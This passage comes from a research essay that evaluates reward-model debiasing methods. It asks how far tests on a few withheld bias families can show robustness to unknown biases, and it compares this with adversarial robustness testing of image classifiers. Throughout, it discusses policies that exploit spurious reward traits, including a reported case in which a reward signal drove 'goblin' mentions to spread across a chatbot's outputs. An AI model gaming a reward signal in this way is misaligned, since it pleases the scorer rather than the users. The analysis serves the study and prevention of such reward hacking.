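Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy throughout, not the bias strength of any trait. Accuracy can also improve because the reward model gets better at recognising quality, which can then outweigh the shortcuts without weakening any of them, as in Alavi's arithmetic. CROME's improved and degraded answers are designed to increase the weight on quality. If this explains most of the accuracy gain, a policy could still earn the same bonus for a spurious trait.

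### How its authors compared the ties

Attaching answers to an unrelated question was one of several ways of making ties that Srivastava and colleagues tried. They also paraphrased answers, and they rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style. The gains over RRM, in percentage points for the pairwise model, were:

| Ties used in training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
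|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

They adopted the unrelated question, which scored best on RewardBench and worst on reWordBench. Apart from the scores, they argue that rewriting an answer may accidentally change its content, and that swapping the question avoids this. But they mention no separate data for making the choice, and their headline result also comes from RewardBench, so there is selection leakage.

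Luck probably contributes little to the chosen version's result, since its RewardBench accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points over three training runs. The greater concern is that the same choice may not do best on other benchmarks, and it didn't on reWordBench. The unrelated-question version's 1.9-point advantage over the version without ties comes almost entirely from the difficult chat questions, where it scored 0.7 points above RRM and the version without ties scored 7.0 below it.

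This problem is less of a concern for the reWordBench gain, because the adopted version had the smallest gain there. The table is evidence against the paper's explanation of why CROME is robust. Training without ties gained 9.2 points on reWordBench, and adding the unrelated-question ties reduced the gain to 8.1. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the improved and degraded answers, and the ties meant to teach indifference to unknown traits added none on this benchmark. Matched-content ties increased the gain by 3.3 points.

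It is also unclear how the weight of the tie loss was chosen. The main text fixes it at 1, but according to an appendix it was tuned on a validation set, which is not identified.

### CROME under optimisation

In best-of-N selection, CROME and the ordinary pairwise model each chose one of N answers by Gemma-2-9B-IT to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared the two choices. With 4 answers, CROME's choice won 28.1% of the time and the ordinary model's won 13.9%. With 32 answers, CROME's won 44.8% and the ordinary model's won 21.9%. The remaining cases were ties.

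Srivastava and colleagues argue that this shows robustness to rare traits, which tend to appear only when N is large. If rare traits were increasingly misleading the ordinary model, CROME should win a growing share of the decided comparisons as N rises. But its share stayed at about two-thirds from N = 4 to N = 32.

Their safety test, which measures how often harmful prompts get a harmful answer, fits the argument better. With two answers to choose from, the rate was 32.8% for the ordinary model, 32.5% for RRM and 32.2% for CROME. With 32 answers, it was 42.1%, 41.7% and 39.4%. As the number of answers grew, CROME's advantage increased, but all three models picked harmful answers more often.

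They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of answers that the reward model ranks first and lowers that of answers it ranks last. After three rounds, they compared the policies with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests. The policy trained with CROME had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for ordinary training. Without the adjustment, RRM was slightly ahead, at 79.6% to CROME's 78.5%.

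The policy trained with CROME wrote answers averaging 3,445 characters, only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The comparison doesn't include the starting policy's average length, so we don't know how much either policy's answers changed in length during training.

The results support transfer to new prompts. They also give some evidence of protection against unnamed biases, mainly from the swapped mathematics formats. Srivastava and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They changed the "much larger set" of spurious traits in their 2025 claim to "a large set" in the 2026 version, and they leave formal guarantees and the limits of generalisation to new spurious correlations to future research.

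### PRISM and the biases it can measure

PRISM needs a way to measure every bias it is meant to remove. A program counts an answer's characters and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates traits such as flattery from 0 to 10. With Δ as the preferred answer's lead, the training loss for Ye and colleagues' method is

−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the scores and each trait)

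K measures how alike the two answers are on the chosen traits, from near 0 when their values are very different to 1 when they are identical. Subtracting K means the winning answer needs a larger score lead when the two are alike, because the traits can't explain why it won. The second term penalises scores that rise or fall with any of the traits. A correlation of 0.5 with one trait adds 0.25 × λ₂ to the loss.

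Both of PRISM's penalties rise from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and fall to 0.06 by the end. Ye and colleagues write that they did not specifically tune these values. If so, the settings gave PRISM little information about the test biases, which counts in its favour.

The choice of traits is odder because it includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity. The loss therefore discourages the reward model from giving higher scores to answers that GPT-4o rates as helpful, though the small weights may prevent much harm.

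PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model with the same base and training collection and 87.0% for GRM, the best of the rival methods compared. PRISM also reports that, on RM-Bench, an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and flattery, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero.

PRISM was right on 90.6% of RM-Bench's easy split but only 46.9% of its hard split, where the worse answer is the more stylish one. Its hard-split score is slightly below chance, and five of the twelve other models in the comparison scored higher. The remaining style bias may come from layout, which PRISM does not measure.

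Correlations can also hide a bias that changes direction between prompts, as triple spaces did in Skywork-V2-8B. The table doesn't include an ordinary model trained on the same data, so it doesn't show how much PRISM changed results on the hard split.

The best argument for PRISM is that it can be extended to new biases. A developer who discovers one needs only a program or a rating prompt that measures it, and the same loss can handle several biases at once. This argument rests mainly on PRISM's design, because Ye and colleagues trained with their chosen traits together and did not test adding a trait later or leaving one out. They acknowledge that PRISM relies on prior knowledge of specific shortcuts and suggest automatic detection as future work. Their theorem bounds the loss on new data, but it doesn't cover traits that PRISM doesn't measure.

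### Extension and transfer in other methods

CIRM also makes a good case for extension because it edits a finished reward model, so a developer would only have to find another trait's neurons to cover it, with no retraining. Its main test is demanding because it measures accuracy on benchmark pairs where a feature and quality disagree, but it uses the same five features the method was given. DIR and CARD train with a label for each bias, and their main tests also support extension more than protection.

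RewardExplainer comes closest to showing extension in practice, because He and colleagues found new biases automatically and then trained against them. A developer could combine it with CIRM or PRISM to shorten the time between discovering a bias and removing it, but any biases the search missed would remain.

Srivastava and colleagues improved models built on three different base models, but they trained a new reward model each time. This shows that their recipe works with all three. Testing whether a correction itself transfers would require reusing a finished correction on another model.

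Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) offer the stronger kind of evidence for patterning, a method that changes how much weight each training example gets. They report a gain of 14.2 points on RM-Bench's hard split and say the weights transferred to other models, although accuracy fell on one safety subset. A developer could therefore work out the weights once and reuse them. But RM-Bench's hard split tests known kinds of style bias, so the gain doesn't show how the same weights would affect a bias nobody has looked for.

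## How far can a few withheld families speak for biases nobody has thought of?

Suppose a debiasing method passes a leave-one-bias-out test on all eight families, and its developer wants to conclude that it will also handle a ninth bias that nobody has described yet. That conclusion assumes that future biases are like random draws from the same pool as the eight, which the test can't check. Leave-one-domain-out selection for image classifiers needs the same assumption, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that it aims for the best average performance across the pool.

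### How a bias gets onto the list

A bias is added to the list of known biases only after somebody has noticed it and found a way to measure it, so the list is not a random sample of all biases.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that appeared recently. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which did not look alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or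 "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

People noticed this bias because the word is rare, funny and easy to count. A reward signal that slightly favoured leaving out a caveat would have been harder to notice. Suppose a method protects against 90% of the biases people tend to notice and 30% of those they don't. If it were tested on eight independent families of the noticeable kind, it would pass on all eight 43% of the time, even though it fails on 70% of the biases people tend to miss.

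The assumption is therefore more reasonable for the next bias that users complain about, which will probably surface much as the goblins did, than for a trait nobody ever remarks on. A tester can make the assumption true by drawing the test families at random from a defined pool, such as a long sealed list of planted traits, but the result then applies only to that pool.

### The best case

Grant the assumption, and let q be the share of the pool on which the method fails. The chance that it passes on K independent families in a row is (1 − q)^K. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

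q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Families tested, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A perfect score on eight families is thus compatible with failure on almost a third of all biases. With one failure among the eight, the bound rises to 47%. The best guess after eight passes is lower. If every failure rate was equally likely before the test, the chance of failing on a ninth family is one in ten.

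K counts withheld families, so testing more reward models or prompts does not increase it. The method in *SteerRM* (2026) switches off style-related features inside a reward model, and it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The abstract also presents results on a controlled non-format bias as a sign that the method generalises across bias types. Even if the developers had withheld that bias completely, a single pass would leave the bound at 95%.

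Fein and colleagues tested their length correction on held-out mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. The average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.076 to 0.007. This is good evidence that the correction works on new questions, but it does not increase K.

Natural biases are also scarce. The automated search of Skywork-V2-8B confirmed ten, so a method that passed on all of them would have an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. Three of the ten appeared on the same topic, conspiracy theories, so they may not be independent.

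### Why the real bound is weaker

Related families provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If length, layout, agreement, expressed confidence and model style always passed or failed together, the test would contain only four independent families, and the bound would be 53% instead of 31%.

Rotating which family is withheld can also make a method look more general than it is. Suppose the eight families form four pairs of close relatives, and a method reduces a bias only when it has trained on a relative. If the tester withholds one family at a time, the method passes all eight tests because the withheld family's partner is still in the training data. Yet it fails on every bias that has no relative on the list. Withholding relatives together prevents this, but only if the tester recognises them.

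The results can also be misleading because all eight folds share a starting model. If that model happens to respond well to debiasing, every fold benefits, and the developer may then use the method on another model that doesn't respond well.

Selective publication can weaken the bound further. A method that fails on a quarter of all biases has a 10% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight independent families. If ten teams each test such a method, there is a 65% chance that at least one will have a perfect score to publish.

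### The precedent from attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers against attacks have tested on withheld attack families for years. An attack is a change to a picture, optimised to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures. Most developers trained and tested against the same kind of attack, often L∞, which limits how far any single pixel may change.

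Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set six other attacks aside for testing. These warped the picture, for example, or covered it with optimised fog or snow. The score for each attack is the network's accuracy under it, as a percentage of the best accuracy that a network reached by training against that very attack. Here are some of the scores for networks trained on L∞ attacks of increasing size:

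| Largest pixel change in training | Score on L∞ | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a size of 4, protection against the known attack, L∞, and protection against the unforeseen attacks improved together. Beyond 8, protection against L∞ kept improving for a while, but protection against the others fell. A developer who looked only at L∞ would have picked size 16 and lost almost five points on the unforeseen attacks compared with size 4. The weight of a debiasing penalty could behave the same way, and the setting that looks best on length bias could do worse on all the other biases.

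However, training on a different known attack, L2, which limits the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, raised the mean on the unforeseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially on every attack except fog, including some that look nothing like L2. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9. The best score on each individual attack was above 80, so even the best of these defences left a gap of about 30 points between attacks the developers had named and those they had not.

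### Average against worst case

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the study under the same title, with eight test attacks and eleven more for tuning defences. They define robustness to unforeseen attacks as expected accuracy over a distribution of attackers, and they make the sampling assumption explicit by modelling that distribution as the eight test attacks, each equally likely. On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 scored 1.6% after ordinary training and 13.9% after L2 training. The 13.9% averages very uneven results, including 39.7% on an attack through image compression and 0.3% on one that overlays coloured polygons.

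In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and compared the average error across the attacks with the largest error on any one of them. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. The worst case is a severe standard because it includes the highest attack strengths.

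For reward models, the worst case matters because a policy moves towards whatever pays most. Suppose ten unrelated traits each add one point to the score, and each appears in 1% of the policy's answers before optimisation. Method A cuts nine of the biases by 90% and misses the tenth. Method B cuts all ten by 70%. Under the formula for the optimised policy, with β = 0.2, the results are:

| | Method A | Method B |
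|---|---|---|
| Average reduction | 81% | 70% |
| Smallest reduction | 0% | 70% |
| Share of answers with a typical trait afterwards | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Share with the most common trait afterwards | 60% | 4.3% |

A has the better average, but its policy puts one spurious trait in most of its answers. At β = 1, where optimisation is much weaker, the trait that A missed would appear in only 2.7% of answers, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

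A method may also do worse on a new family than on any of the eight withheld ones. If past and future families come from the same pool, the chance that it does worse on a ninth family than on all eight is one in nine. With ten new families, the chance that this happens at least once is 10/18, or 56%. Even a low failure rate gives limited comfort, because an optimised policy can exploit any bias that remains. A method that fails on only 5% of biases has an 8% chance of handling 50 independent ones without a miss.

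With worst-case reporting, one noisy measurement or one bias that no method can remove can decide the whole result. Dai and colleagues handle the second problem by dividing a model's accuracy on each attack by the best accuracy any model achieves on it. For debiasing, a tester could divide the reduction in bias when a family is withheld by the reduction when it is named, so reductions of 15% and 80% would give 19%. Another drawback is that the worst family may be one the policy never discovers, as could be true of triple spaces.

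Reporting the result for every family avoids a choice between the average and the minimum, and can expose failures even among named biases. The neuron-editing method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* held overall accuracy steady and improved results on pairs where length, word overlap with the prompt or exclamation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell on the equivalent pairs for paragraph count, possibly because the edits for different biases interfered with one another.

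In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) looked at each subset separately, so they could trace their method's loss on a safety subset to a small class of training pairs. They confirmed the cause with an ablation.

### Should developers have to withhold families?

On one view, results on withheld families are the only direct evidence of generalisation, so anyone who claims generalisation should have to report them. Kang and colleagues make this case for image classifiers. They argue that attackers adapt, and give the example of advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. A defence tested only on known attacks will look safer than it is. They add that testing against their six attacks does not guarantee robustness to every attack.

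The same reasoning applies to reward models. Developers already suggest that their methods generalise across bias types, as in the *SteerRM* abstract, and a requirement would make them state how many families support that suggestion. Failures are also informative, because they don't depend on the sampling assumption. If a withheld bias stays the same or grows after debiasing, the claim to protect against every unnamed bias is false, whatever pool that bias came from.

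The opposing view is that such tests measure breadth within the biases people already know, and that a good result can give false assurance. Lamparth and colleagues similarly say that lists of traits measured on an optimised policy can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel", meaning that no other trait on the list grew when debiasing suppressed its target. On this view, developers should focus on watching what policies do and searching repeatedly for new biases. For example, users and staff noticed ChatGPT's goblin mentions, which OpenAI contrasts with bugs that show up in a failing evaluation. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, yet during training mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. A test of the reward model alone would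 not have revealed that spread. Developers can train against whatever a search finds, as He and colleagues did.

Monitoring finds biases late. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI had to suppress the creatures with an added instruction. Monitoring also depends on people noticing biases, so it misses many of the ones that never reach a list of families.

The case for requiring withheld families is strongest when someone is choosing between two debiasing methods. Tests on withheld families can show before release that one method transfers better than the other, whereas monitoring would require training and deploying a policy for each. These tests are much weaker evidence that a particular policy is free of unknown biases, since even a perfect score on eight families leaves a bound of 31% in the best case. A requirement could reduce the risk of false assurance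 by making developers publish the number of independent families, their sources, the result for each and the bound. A developer who makes no claim about unnamed biases would probably learn more by using the same computing power to search for biases and check the optimised policy.
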